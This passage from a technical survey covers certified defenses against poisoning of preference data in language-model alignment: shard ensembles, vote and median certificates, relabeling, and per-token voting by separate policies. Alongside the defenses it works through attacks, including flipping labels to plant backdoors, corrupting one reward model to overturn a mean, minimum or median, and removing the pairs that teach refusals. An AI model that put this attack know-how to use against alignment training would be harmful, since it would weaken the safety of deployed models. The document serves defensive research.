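Digits are easy enough to classify that DPA works well even with tiny shards. With 3,000 shards, the average member classified only about half the test digits correctly, but the members' vote was right 93% of the time. DPA did worse on the photographs in CIFAR-10, which are harder to classify. With 250 shards, each DPA member trained on about 200 images, and members averaged 35% accuracy, compared with 86% under SS-DPA. Adding shards made DPA's certificates smaller on this dataset because the members became too inaccurate to agree.

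These results are from 2020. Wang, Levine and Feizi later improved on DPA by giving each item to several members in overlapping groups, which let them measure more precisely the damage one item could do. This raised the share of certified test images by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 3.87 on CIFAR-10, but required several times as many models.

In an extreme case of SS-DPA, Levine and Feizi trained an ensemble to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, giving each member a single label. The unlabeled images already formed two clear clusters, so the labels were needed only to identify which digit each cluster represented. The ensemble was 95.5% accurate, and every correct answer could withstand 5,952 flips among 13,007 labels. An attacker who controls only labels has little power when most of the information comes from trusted data, as it did here from the images.

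SS-DPA would suit preference data if the developer wrote or chose all the prompts, generated all the responses and asked outsiders only to choose among them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the lab sent contractors a prompt with four responses and received only the number of the best one. The shared features could come from a language model whose weights stay fixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a reward model of this kind, training a single layer to turn features from a frozen Gemma 2 model into a score. In a label-only ensemble, a separate copy of that layer could be trained on each shard, which would take little compute.

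The variant is unsuitable when outsiders supply the text, as in the attacks by Rando and Tramèr and by Baumgärtner and colleagues. It can also fail when the developer collects labels in rounds. If the responses in the second round come from a policy tuned on the first round's labels, a flipped label in the first round changes the text that every member later trains on. The same happens in active learning, where the developer uses earlier labels to help choose which pairs to send out next.

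### What all the members share

A certificate covers changes to the data that the developer split. It does not cover anything that all the members share, because a shared flaw can change every vote at once.

The pretrained model is the largest shared component. Ghitu and Wicker trained all 20 members from the same base model, and they state that their certificates cover only changes to the preference data. The certificates also don't cover supervised tuning done once, before the split, so poisoned refusal examples like those of Sanderson and colleagues would affect every member. Tuning each member on a separate part of the instruction data would extend the certificate to this stage, but each member would learn from fewer instructions.

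Training settings are easier to overlook. Ghitu and Wicker adjusted the learning rate and a few other settings for each base model, then used the same values for all 20 members. If a developer chooses such values by measuring accuracy on comparisons from the untrusted pool, one poisoned comparison could change the choice and therefore every member. The same risk arises if the developer uses scores on a common validation set to choose which saved version of each model to keep. The developer can avoid it by fixing the settings in advance, choosing them on trusted data, or tuning each member's settings on held-out comparisons from its own shard.

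The reward models and the policy can also share prompts. In the PPO experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, the poisoned dataset that trained the reward model also supplied the data for tuning the policy, so splitting the comparisons among several reward models would not have kept the trigger prompts out of the policy's training. A certificate also does not cover what users type after deployment, so a prompt that defeats the safety training of the shared base model may defeat every member of the ensemble.

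## Combining reward models by vote or median

The rule that combines the reward models determines whether a few corrupted ones can change the ensemble's output. A majority vote is the simplest rule with a robustness guarantee.

### The vote-margin theorem

Suppose $k$ shard models compare two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. Let $n_A$ be the number that score A higher and $n_B$ the number that score B higher, with A ahead. Levine and Feizi proved their theorem for classifiers with any number of classes. For a choice between two responses it reduces to

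$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 0 if A wins a tied vote and 1 if B does. One changed comparison alters at most one shard, and at worst the corrupted model moves its vote from A to B. A loses a vote and B gains one, so the margin shrinks by two. After $q$ changes the margin is at least $n_A - n_B - 2q$, and A still wins if this is above zero, or equal to zero when ties go to A.

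If 21 shard models vote 17–4 for A, the margin is 13 and the certified radius is 6. Corrupting six models can reduce the vote to 11–10, which A still wins, but corrupting a seventh can make it 10–11. The result therefore withstands six flipped labels, or three if the shard hash includes the label.

The tie rule affects the radius only when the margin is even. If 20 models split 14–6, the radius is 4 when ties go to A and 3 when they go to B. Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the class with the lower number. For responses, a developer could favor whichever comes first alphabetically. If a coin toss decides ties, the radius must be calculated as if A loses the toss. A model that gives both responses the same score can abstain, and the formula still holds because corrupting an abstaining model shifts the margin by only one.

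A vote among many responses usually has a smaller radius. In the general theorem, the radius depends on the gap between the winner and the runner-up. If 21 models each pick a favorite from 16 responses and the top three get 9, 7 and 5 votes, the radius is at most 1. Eisenstein and colleagues found that two reward models with different pretraining seeds usually disagreed about the best of 16 responses, so narrow leads may be common.

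*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) applies the same formula to an ensemble that splits the columns of a data table instead of the rows. According to the paper, the formula is tight if one change can control a model's vote. A larger certificate therefore requires some knowledge of how hard each model is to corrupt.

The vote-margin theorem is conservative because it uses no such knowledge and relies on the worst-case shard assumption. An attacker may also waste changes on shards that already vote for B or are already corrupted.

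An ensemble can resist far more poisoning than its certificate guarantees. A vote of 20 models can certify robustness to at most ten changes. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference dataset, which was far more than that, yet their attacks on the ensemble rarely succeeded.

### From votes to a median

A vote picks a winning response but doesn't produce the score a developer needs to train a policy by reinforcement learning or to reject responses below a threshold. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, showed that a vote-counting certificate also works for numerical predictions if the ensemble outputs the median.

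They choose a threshold $\xi$ and ask how many training changes it would take to push the median above it. Let $V_l$ be the set of members' outputs that are at most $\xi$, and let $T$ be the number of members, which is odd and equals $k$ for a partitioned ensemble. The median is certain to stay at or below $\xi$ after any

$$r = |V_l| - \lceil T/2 \rceil$$

changes. For the median to be at most $\xi$, at least $\lceil T/2 \rceil$ outputs must be at most $\xi$, and each changed training item can remove at most one output from that group. The formula counts how many the group can spare.

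In their example, five models output 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the threshold is 5.4. Four outputs are below the threshold and three are needed to keep the median below it, so the radius is 1. Replacing the 2 with a huge number raises the median from 4 to 5, still below 5.4. Replacing the 3 as well raises it to 6, which is above the threshold. A lower bound on the median works the same way with the signs reversed, and a certificate that the median stays between two limits has the smaller of the two radii.

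The vote between two responses is a special case. If each member's gap is its score for A minus its score for B, the median gap is positive exactly when most members prefer A. With 17 positive gaps out of 21 and a threshold of zero, the radius is $17 - 11 = 6$, as before.

The same counting argument also limits how far a median can move. After $q$ corruptions, the median must lie between the outputs that were $q$ places below and $q$ places above the middle of the $T$ sorted outputs. For the five models above, one corrupted member can move the median only within the range 3 to 5, two can move it within 2 to 6, and three can move it to any value.

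Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods on tabular data such as house prices, using simple models. One dataset covered about 2,600 house sales in Ames, Iowa, and a prediction counted as safe if it was guaranteed to stay within 15% of the true price. Their best ensemble, which trained its members on overlapping parts of the data, certified half the test predictions against changes to 1% of the training set.

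### Members that are harder to corrupt

Corrupting some models requires changing more than one item. Let $c_i$ be the number of changes needed to push member $i$'s output across the threshold. To move the median across the threshold, an attacker must corrupt $m = |V_l| - \lceil T/2 \rceil + 1$ members on the safe side, and will choose those with the smallest $c_i$. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that the radius is then the sum of the $m$ smallest $c_i$, minus one.

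Suppose that corrupting the models that output 2, 3, 4 and 5 takes 3, 4, 5 and 6 changes, respectively. The attacker has to corrupt two of them, which takes at least $3 + 4 = 7$ changes, so the median withstands 6. A cruder bound, which counts only the one model whose corruption the ensemble can tolerate, gives 3. If each model takes one change to corrupt, the formula gives the ordinary radius. In the 17–4 vote, if each of the 17 models took two changes to corrupt, the radius would rise from 6 to $7 \times 2 - 1 = 13$.

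Getting a similar gain by adding shards would mean roughly doubling their number and halving the data in each. The weighted bound is difficult to use because it requires proving how many deletions it takes to corrupt each member. Hammoudeh and Lowd knew of no efficient general method, so they trained one model on the full shard and then another with each item left out in turn. If all of these models output values on the same side of the threshold, no single deletion can corrupt the member, so corrupting it takes at least 2. For 21 shards of 200 comparisons, this requires $21 \times 201 = 4{,}221$ training runs. Proving that a member takes at least 3 deletions to corrupt would require around 100 times as many.

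The brute-force check covers only deletions, but it is still useful against an attacker who can only insert comparisons. Deleting the inserted comparisons from the poisoned dataset restores the clean one, so a certificate against deletions shows that the output would have been the same on clean data. Retraining with each label flipped in turn extends the check to an attacker who can only flip labels. Thousands of retraining runs might be feasible if each member is a single small layer on top of a fixed language model.

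### Putting the scores on one scale

The median certificate assumes that the members' scores are comparable. Scores from reward models trained on comparisons aren't, because each model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that if the constants differ, a median or minimum of the scores is "meaningless". The made-up scores below show why.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Median |
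|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −199 | −99 | 0 | 101 | 201 | 0 |
| B | −200 | −100 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 1 |

Four of the five models score A higher, but B has the higher median score. Model 3 has the middle constant, so its scores determine the result. Under the minimum rule, model 1 would always determine it. Voting avoids this problem because each model compares the responses on its own scale. Averaging also avoids it because the constants cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other.

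Eisenstein and colleagues remove most of the ambiguity during training by adding a small penalty on $\big(s(x,\text{preferred}) + s(x,\text{rejected})\big)^2$, which pulls the two scores in each comparison toward opposite sides of zero. Computing the penalty for a shard model requires only that shard's data, so the certificate still holds. But the penalty applies only to training prompts, and the scores may be less well centered for unfamiliar prompts.

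Another approach is to subtract the score of a fixed reference response to the same prompt:

$$a_i(x,y) = s_i(x,y) - s_i(x,y_{\text{ref}}).$$

The constant cancels exactly, and a positive anchored score $a_i$ means that member $i$ scores the response above the reference. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. A canned refusal is too low a standard for helpfulness, so the paper instead sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the scores as the reference.

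Members' scores can also differ in scale. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the scale in principle, but members learn larger or smaller score gaps depending on how noisy their labels are and how long they train. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that learned reward models are often determined only up to a shift and a rescaling. To correct for this, a developer can divide each member's anchored scores by their typical spread on a fixed set of trusted responses.

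In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) study the same problem for human voters, such as peer reviewers who use the rating scale differently. They prove that rescaling each voter's scores separately can fail when voters rate only some of the options. They also warn that choosing reference items from the voters' own data usually lets one voter change the result sharply, because a small change in the data can replace the reference. A reward-model ensemble avoids the first problem because every member can score every response. To avoid the second, the references and the rescaling should come from trusted text fixed in advance. If the references come from a policy that the attacker has influenced, every member's anchored scores can shift at once.

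Anchoring is less suitable for choosing responses across many prompts. In *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), six reward models picked the best 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score on reference responses left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it removed information about which prompts had better responses overall. As a result, the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and the size of the loss depended on which language model wrote the references. Models trained on ratings of single responses have no free constant, so a developer who wants to filter a whole dataset with an ensemble may do better with ratings than with comparisons.

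### Votes can go in circles

A single reward model always ranks responses consistently because it assigns each one a single number, but majority votes among several models might not produce a consistent ranking. The table below shows three models' anchored scores for responses A, B and C.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
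| C | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Models 1 and 3 rank A above B, models 1 and 2 rank B above C, and models 2 and 3 rank C above A. Each response loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. If a developer picks a response through a series of head-to-head votes, the order of the votes decides the winner.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle. With as few as three voters who draw their rankings at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This holds even if some rankings are much more likely than others. Shard models usually start from the same network and learn from similar data, so they agree more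 than random voters do, and cycles are probably rarer among them.

Strong majorities rule out short cycles. With 21 members, a three-way cycle is impossible if every pair has a radius of at least 4. A member with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities in such a cycle, so at least one of the votes must be 14–7 or closer, which gives it a radius of 3 or less.

Ranking responses by their median anchored score cannot produce a cycle, because each response gets a single number. In the table, the median ranks A first, then C, then B. In *Majority Judgment*, Balinski and Laraki advocate a similar method for elections, in which voters grade candidates on a common scale. They argue that it avoids Condorcet's paradox.

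The median gives a consistent ranking, but that ranking can go against the majority. Here it places A above C, although two of the three models score C higher. The ranking can also depend on the reference response. Suppose the developer switches to a new reference that the three models score at 3, 0 and 3 on the current scale. Subtracting those scores changes the medians to 1 for A, −1 for B and 2 for C, so C now ranks first, even though each model still ranks every pair the same way.

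A comparison of two medians can also be easier to attack than a vote. Suppose five models score response A at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each scores response B one point lower. The vote is unanimous for A and has a radius of 2, and the medians are 3 for A and 2 for B. An attacker who controls only the middle model can change its scores to −100 for A and 100 for B. The medians then become 2 for A and 3 for B, so B wins.

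This is consistent with Hammoudeh and Lowd's theorem, which compares a median with a fixed threshold. To certify that A's median stays above B's, a developer can pick a threshold between the two and certify that A's median stays above it and B's stays below it. In this example, only three of A's scores are above the threshold and only three of B's are below it, so the radius is zero. The median ranking is robust when the differences between members are small compared with the gap between the responses. Anchoring and rescaling reduce those differences, but they can't remove real disagreement.

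For two responses, a direct vote is therefore the better choice. With more than two, a developer could first check whether one response beats every other head to head. If one does, its smallest pairwise radius certifies the choice, because the response still beats every rival after that many changes. If none does, the developer can use the median. Liu and colleagues show that for random voters, the chance that one response beats all the others approaches zero as the number of responses grows, so the median may be needed more often when there are many responses.

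### What one corrupted member can do

Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. did not study an attacker who controls a reward model in the ensemble, but such an attacker's effect follows from the formulas for the combination rules they compared.

Suppose five members give a good response anchored scores of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 2, and a bad response scores of −2, −1, −1, 0 and −1. An attacker then takes over the fifth member and can make it output any number. The table shows each rule's scores before the attack, and how far the attacker can lower the good response's score or raise the bad one's. The variance penalty uses $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues in best-of-$n$ sampling.

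| Rule | Good, before | Bad, before | Lowest for good | Highest for bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −1.0 | no limit | no limit |
| Minimum | 1.0 | −2.0 | no limit | −2.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.8 | −1.2 | no limit | −1.08 |
| Median | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

**Mean.** If the corrupted member scores the good response 0 and the bad one 20, the means become 1.6 and 3.2, and the bad response wins. The corrupted member must score the bad response more than 12 points higher to outweigh the four honest members, which each favor the good response by three points. With 21 members and the same gap among the honest ones, it would need a lead of more than 60. Training on comparisons does little to push a reward model toward a gap that large, since a lead of 5 already predicts the label with 99% confidence. A mean over many members may therefore resist poisoning reasonably well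 in practice, but it has no certificate.

The mean can be certified if the scores are bounded. If each member outputs $\sigma(a_i)$, its estimated probability that the response beats the reference, then each corrupted member can change the gap between two responses' mean scores by at most $2/k$. With 21 members and a gap of 0.5, the higher-scoring response stays ahead even if five members are corrupted. A vote is the extreme case, in which each member's gap is either 1 or −1.

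Wang and colleagues use $\log \sigma(a_i)$ instead, which never exceeds zero but has no lower limit, so one corrupted member can still give a good response a very low combined score. They designed it to combine rewards for separate goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, where a very low score on one goal should count heavily.

When the ensemble uses the minimum score, a corrupted member cannot raise the result above the lowest honest score, so the bad response stays at −2. But if the corrupted member scores the good response −3, that becomes the minimum and the bad response wins. Attacking the mean would require a much larger distortion. Adding members makes the attack on the minimum easier, because any one of them can lower the score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse than the other rules even without an attacker.

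The minimum works better as a gate, where a system shows a response only if all 21 members score it above some threshold and otherwise gives a standard refusal. If 17 members reject a harmful response, an attacker has to corrupt all 17 to get it through, so the rejection has a radius of 16. Accepting a good response has a radius of zero, because the attacker can block it by corrupting any one member.

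With a variance penalty, a corrupted member can raise the bad response's combined score only slightly, because an extreme score adds more to the penalty than to the mean. For $k$ members, the largest possible gain over the honest average is $1/(4\lambda(k-1))$, or 0.125 in this example. But an extreme score in either direction lowers the result, so an attacker can make the good response lose by scoring it very high. If the corrupted member gives the good response a 10, the mean rises to 3.6 and the variance to 10.64, so the combined score falls to −1.72, below the bad response's −1.2.

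In this example, the fifth member cannot move either response's median, whatever it outputs. Even two corrupted members could lower the good response's median only to 1 and raise the bad response's only to 0. This protection depends on the honest scores being close together. If five members output 0, 0, 5, 5 and 5, corrupting one of the members that output 5 can drop the median from 5 to 0.

Allouah and colleagues give a modified median that limits such jumps. It chooses the number $z$ that minimizes

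$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_i |z - a_i|,$$

where $L$ is a constant that the developer sets. Removing or adding one voter then moves the result by at most $L$, so corrupting a member, which replaces one score with another, moves it by at most $2L$. The squared term pulls every result toward zero and keeps it between $-kL$ and $kL$. With 21 members and $L = 0.1$, three corrupted members can shift a score by at most 0.6, but no response can score above 2.1, however good the members think it is.

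## Training one policy on the combined reward

A vote or a median protects each reward query separately, where a query is a request to compare or score responses to one prompt. Reinforcement learning uses many thousands of queries, and the final policy depends on all of them, so the policy usually has no certificate even if most of the answers do.

### How the guarantee gets lost

Suppose the policy writes two responses to each of 200 prompts, the ensemble votes on each pair, and the update makes the winners more likely. The attacker can change three comparisons in the preference data. For 190 of the votes (95%), the certified radius is at least 3, so the attacker can't change the winner. The attacker may be able to reverse the other ten.

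Poisoning has a limited effect on the first update. If each pair contributes a vector of length at most $G$ to the average gradient, reversing a vote changes that contribution by at most $2G$, and ten reversals shift the average by at most $10 \times 2G/200 = 0.1G$. But the policy now has slightly different weights, so it may write different responses to the next 200 prompts. The clean run's certificates for that batch apply to responses that the poisoned run may never produce, so the 5% figure no longer limits the damage from the second batch onward.

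The certified share can also fall during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses dropped toward 50% as the policy moved away from its starting point. They used a single reward model and unpoisoned data, but shard models would probably also agree less on unfamiliar text.

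Shard models probably disagree most often on unusual prompts, which is where an attacker would put a trigger, so the uncertified 5% are unlikely to be a random sample. Accuracy on clean comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem, as Baumgärtner and colleagues also found. 5% may be enough for an attack, since Sanderson and colleagues planted a reliable backdoor by flipping 2% of the comparisons, although they could choose which ones.

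The whole run keeps a certificate if every vote has a radius of at least $r$. The first batch comes from a trusted starting policy, so it is the same with or without the attack. If all its votes are certified, the first update is also the same, so the second batch is the same, and so on to the end. The argument requires repeatable training and almost perfect agreement. If 99.99% of votes were certified, a run with 200,000 votes would still contain about 20 that were not. It also requires training on votes rather than median scores, because a median certificate only keeps a score within a range, and even a small change in the score changes the update.

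### Certifying the direction of an update

Ono and colleagues introduced SignCert-PO in April 2026. It attaches a certified radius to each response used in an update. The method builds on a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the policy generates $K$ responses to a prompt. Each response's advantage $A_j$ is its score minus the group's average score. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an advantage with the wrong sign changes the response's probability in the wrong direction.

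The reward model turns each response into a feature vector $h_j$, and its last layer multiplies the features by weights $w$ to get a score. Ono and colleagues prove that the smallest change in $w$ that can flip the sign of the advantage has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert},$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. A response gets a small radius if its score is close to the average or its features are unusual. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, which shrinks the updates that are easy to reverse. The developer chooses what fraction of each batch should have a radius below $\epsilon$, and for those responses the multiplier is negative, so the update goes the other way.

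A 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy trained with SignCert-PO wrote summaries of Reddit posts that beat human-written ones 60.0% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The same algorithm without the weighting reached 21.0%, and a variance-penalized ensemble of three smaller reward models reached 6.1%. SignCert-PO had the best result in five of six combinations of model and task. In the sixth, which used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, it reached 66.0% and another method reached 78.3%.

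These experiments tested reward hacking, not poisoning, and $\Delta_j$ is a distance between weights, not a number of comparisons. Converting one into the other requires a limit on how far a single comparison can move the weights. Such a limit exists if the features are frozen and the developer fits only $w$, minimizing the average Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$. Flipping a label then shifts the average gradient by $u/N$, where $u$ is the difference between the two responses' features. If $u$ has length at most $U$, then $q$ flips move the best $w$ by at most $qU/(\lambda N)$, and the sign is safe while

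$$q < \frac{\lambda N \Delta_j}{U}.$$

With $N = 30{,}000$, $\lambda = 0.01$, $U = 1$ and $\Delta_j = 0.1$, up to 29 flips can't change the sign. The formula doesn't apply to Ono and colleagues' reward model because they trained all of it, so a poisoned comparison could also change the features. They show that, to a first approximation, letting all the parameters vary can only make the radius smaller. Even a valid count of comparisons would cover only one update on one set of responses, and the rest of the run could still diverge.

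### Choosing among responses from a trusted generator

The problem disappears if the ensemble's outputs don't affect its later inputs. The simplest way to do this is to skip policy training and use the ensemble only to choose among responses. A trusted generator, a language model that never trained on the untrusted comparisons, writes $m$ responses to the user's prompt, and the ensemble picks one. With a fixed random seed, the $m$ responses are the same whatever the attacker did, so a certificate for the choice covers the text the user sees.

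The size of the certificate depends on the voting method. Suppose 21 shard models choose among four responses, and their first choices split 9, 6, 3 and 3 for A, B, C and D. Under plurality voting, A leads B by three votes, so the radius is 1. But if the models that put C or D first all prefer A to B, then A beats B by 15–6 head to head. If A also beats C and D by 18–3 each, the radius under pairwise voting is 4.

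When head-to-head votes form a cycle, a developer can also use the two-round vote in *Run-Off Election* (2023), which was designed for classifiers. The two options with the most first choices advance to a final, where every model votes again. In this example the final has a radius of 4, but four changes could keep A out of it by leaving A with 5 first choices against 6 each for B and C. With ties going to A, the overall radius is 3.

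An uncertified choice is also less dangerous here than in policy training, because even a fully corrupted ensemble can only pick a response that the generator wrote. If the generator writes a harmful response to some prompt with probability $p$, and the ensemble picks from $m$ responses, the user gets a harmful one with probability at most $mp$. For $p = 0.1\%$ and $m = 16$, this limit is 1.6%. With $m = 1{,}000$, at least one harmful response appears 63% of the time, and a corrupted ensemble would select it. A small $m$ is therefore safer, but it gives an uncorrupted ensemble fewer responses to choose from. For any $m$, the generator itself doesn't improve.

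### Relabeling a trusted set of pairs

A developer who wants a single improved policy can use the ensemble to label new data. The developer collects a fixed set of prompts, has a trusted generator write two responses to each, has the shard models vote on every pair, and trains one policy on the winning labels with DPO. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) criticizes ensemble defenses because they may need to evaluate thousands of models for each prediction. Relabeling avoids this at deployment because users interact only with the single trained policy.

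If every label has a radius of at least $r$, the new training set is identical for every dataset within $r$ changes of the original. If training is repeatable, it then produces a policy with the same weights. This guarantee is stronger than a certificate for one output because it covers every prompt, including prompts with a trigger. It holds for any number of labels, since all the certificates hold at once for the same altered dataset.

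Some labels will almost certainly fall short of the required radius. Discarding them protects the labels that remain, since a certificate computed on poisoned data also covers the clean data, but the attacker can still influence which pairs remain. With 21 shard models, a radius of 3 requires a vote of 14–7 or better, and the table shows the possible effects of three changes.

| Vote on clean data | Without an attack | What three changes can do |
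|---|---|---|
| 17–4 or wider | Kept | Nothing |
| 14–7 to 16–5 | Kept | Remove the pair |
| 11–10 to 13–8 | Discarded | Add the pair, with its original label |

An attacker could use this to remove many of the pairs that teach the policy to refuse a certain kind of request. The policy could then come out less safe even though every label in the final dataset would be correct by the clean ensemble's standard.

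Raising the threshold changes which vote counts are vulnerable, but not how many. With a budget of $r$ changes, an attacker can push a pair across the threshold if it has one of the $2r$ counts closest to it. If no pair has one of those counts, the selection is certified along with the labels. That is unlikely with 21 shards, where six of the winner's 11 possible counts are vulnerable for $r = 3$. With 101 shards, six of 51 are vulnerable, but each shard model is trained on about a fifth as much data.

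Keeping every pair with its majority label, certified or not, may be a better repair. The attacker then can't add or remove pairs. The relabeled data differs from the clean version by at most $K$ flipped labels, where $K$ is the number of uncertified pairs.

The true maximum is often smaller, because the attacker has to use the same captured shards for every pair. To reverse a 12–9 vote, the attacker must have captured at least two of the 12 models on the winning side, and 61% of the possible sets of three shards include two or more of those models. There are only 1,330 ways to choose three shards out of 21, so the developer can check them all and use the highest number of reversals as $K$. *Run-Off Election* mentions a similar idea for classifiers from Chen and colleagues, who certify the overall accuracy on a test set without certifying any particular prediction.

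The developer can then use a training method designed to tolerate $K$ flips. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes two. Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest impact and trains on the rest, while a softer version keeps them all but gives the high-impact ones less weight. The paper bounds how far each method's gradient can be from the gradient of ordinary DPO on clean data, for any fixed set of at most $K$ flips. Part of the bound comes from the trimming itself, which also discards honest comparisons. Combining either method with relabeling looks promising, but it would only limit the error in the gradient and would not guarantee the same policy.

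### Noisy labels for a student

Relabeling closely resembles an older method from privacy research, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) train "teacher" models on disjoint parts of a sensitive dataset. The teachers vote on labels for public data, and a "student" model learns from those labels. Only the student is released. *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* (2023) explains that the privacy analysis depends on how much one record can change the vote counts. One record can again change at most one member's vote.

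PATE adds random noise to the counts before picking the winner:

$$\text{label} = \arg\max_i \big\{ n_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2) \big\}.$$

Papernot and colleagues also discard examples on which the teachers disagree. They faced the same difficulty as certified relabeling, because the decision to discard an example can reveal something about the private data, so they added noise to that decision too. Suppose the 21 shard models keep a pair when the winner's vote count plus noise is at least 13.5. Without noise, one changed vote can determine whether the pair is kept. With noise that has a standard deviation of 4, that change lowers the chance of keeping the pair from 55% to 45%. The noise also causes about 3% of unanimous pairs to be discarded.

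Adding noise makes the guarantee probabilistic. Under pure differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$, changing one training item can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $r$ changes can multiply it by at most $e^{r\varepsilon}$. If training on clean data produces a policy with some dangerous behavior in 0.1% of runs and $\varepsilon = 1$, three changes can raise this to at most about 2%. Ten changes allow a factor of 22,000, which puts the bound above 100% and makes it useless. PATE's guarantee also includes a small failure probability, and its best figures for $\varepsilon$ depend on how strongly the teachers agree on the actual data. An attacker who changes several items can alter that agreement, so those figures can't just be multiplied by $r$.

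Each label in PATE also adds to the privacy loss, so Papernot and colleagues limit the number of labels that the student may request. A vote certificate does not weaken as more labels are issued, so a developer can relabel a million pairs as safely as one.

### Policies trained on votes so far

A search found no study that trains a policy on the vote or median of reward models fitted to fixed, separate shards. The closest method is FedBiscuit, from *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which is designed to learn from users' preferences without collecting their data. Users' devices train "selectors", models that read two responses and pick the better one, and a server averages the devices' updates. FedBiscuit keeps three or five selectors and divides the users among them according to which best fits their preferences. The server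 then generates pairs of responses to its own prompts, labels each pair by a majority vote of the selectors, and trains one policy on the labels with DPO.

The vote didn't consistently improve the policy. Wu, Liu and colleagues used comparisons from 53 annotators to train a Gemma model to summarize Reddit posts. Another language model judged the Gemma model's summaries against human-written ones.

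| Selectors built on | One selector | Three, by vote | Five, by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 (0.5B) | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma (2B) | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% |

All of these beat the starting model, which won 67.3% of the time, so voted labels can train a useful policy. But the experiments included no attack, and FedBiscuit has a certified radius of zero because one malicious user can influence every selector. Randomly chosen users train each selector in turn during a warm-up phase, and the server later regroups users at regular intervals. Dropping the shared warm-up and permanently assigning each user to one selector, by a hash of the account name, would limit each malicious user to one selector. A unanimous vote of five selectors would then withstand two malicious users.

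Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) use a median instead in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a purely theoretical study. They fit a separate linear reward to each labeler's comparisons and take the median of each coefficient across labelers. Because the fitted coefficients are uncertain, they choose the policy with the best worst case across all medians consistent with the data. In an earlier method that maximizes the labelers' average reward, a single dishonest labeler can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something nobody else cares about.

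With the median, a labeler's gain from lying is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler. The proof assumes that policies can adjust each feature's average independently. It also measures the gain by the labeler's own true reward, so it has little bearing on a saboteur who only wants to harm the policy. Unlike a certificate, it doesn't show that the policy would stay the same when a labeler lies.

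### Keeping the policies separate

A developer can also keep the shards separate throughout training. The developer trains one policy per shard, either directly with DPO or through that shard's own reward model and reinforcement learning, and the system combines the policies' outputs when a user sends a prompt. One bad reward can still send a policy's training off course, but the damage stays within that shard. The worst-case shard assumption already treats that shard as lost, however many reward queries the training used.

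Ghitu and Wicker took this approach with their 20 DPO policies, which vote on each token of a response. The approach certifies outputs without a trusted generator or a trusted set of pairs, but the developer has to run every policy for every response.

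## Combining separately trained policies as they generate text

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If several policies vote on every token, an attacker who changes the outcome of one early vote also changes the text that all the policies read afterwards. Researchers first worked on this problem in reinforcement learning, where each action changes the situation that a policy faces next.

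### Game-playing policies that vote on actions

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recordings of earlier play. Each training item is a trajectory, a record of the states, actions and rewards in one stretch of play. COPA hashes the trajectories into shards, trains one policy on each shard, and has the policies vote on each action.

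The vote-margin theorem certifies each action separately. If 50 policies vote 40–10 for braking, corrupting 14 of them can't change the decision. But this certificate covers only one state, which the game may never reach if the attacker changes an earlier action. Wu, Li and colleagues therefore also certify a minimum total reward. Their algorithm lists every action that could win the first vote after $K$ corruptions, follows each one to the next state, and repeats. The attacker can't push the total reward below the lowest total among these paths. The search assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result.

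Listing the possible actions requires a test for whether a particular action can win. Let $n_a$ be the number of votes for action $a$. It can win after $K$ corruptions exactly when

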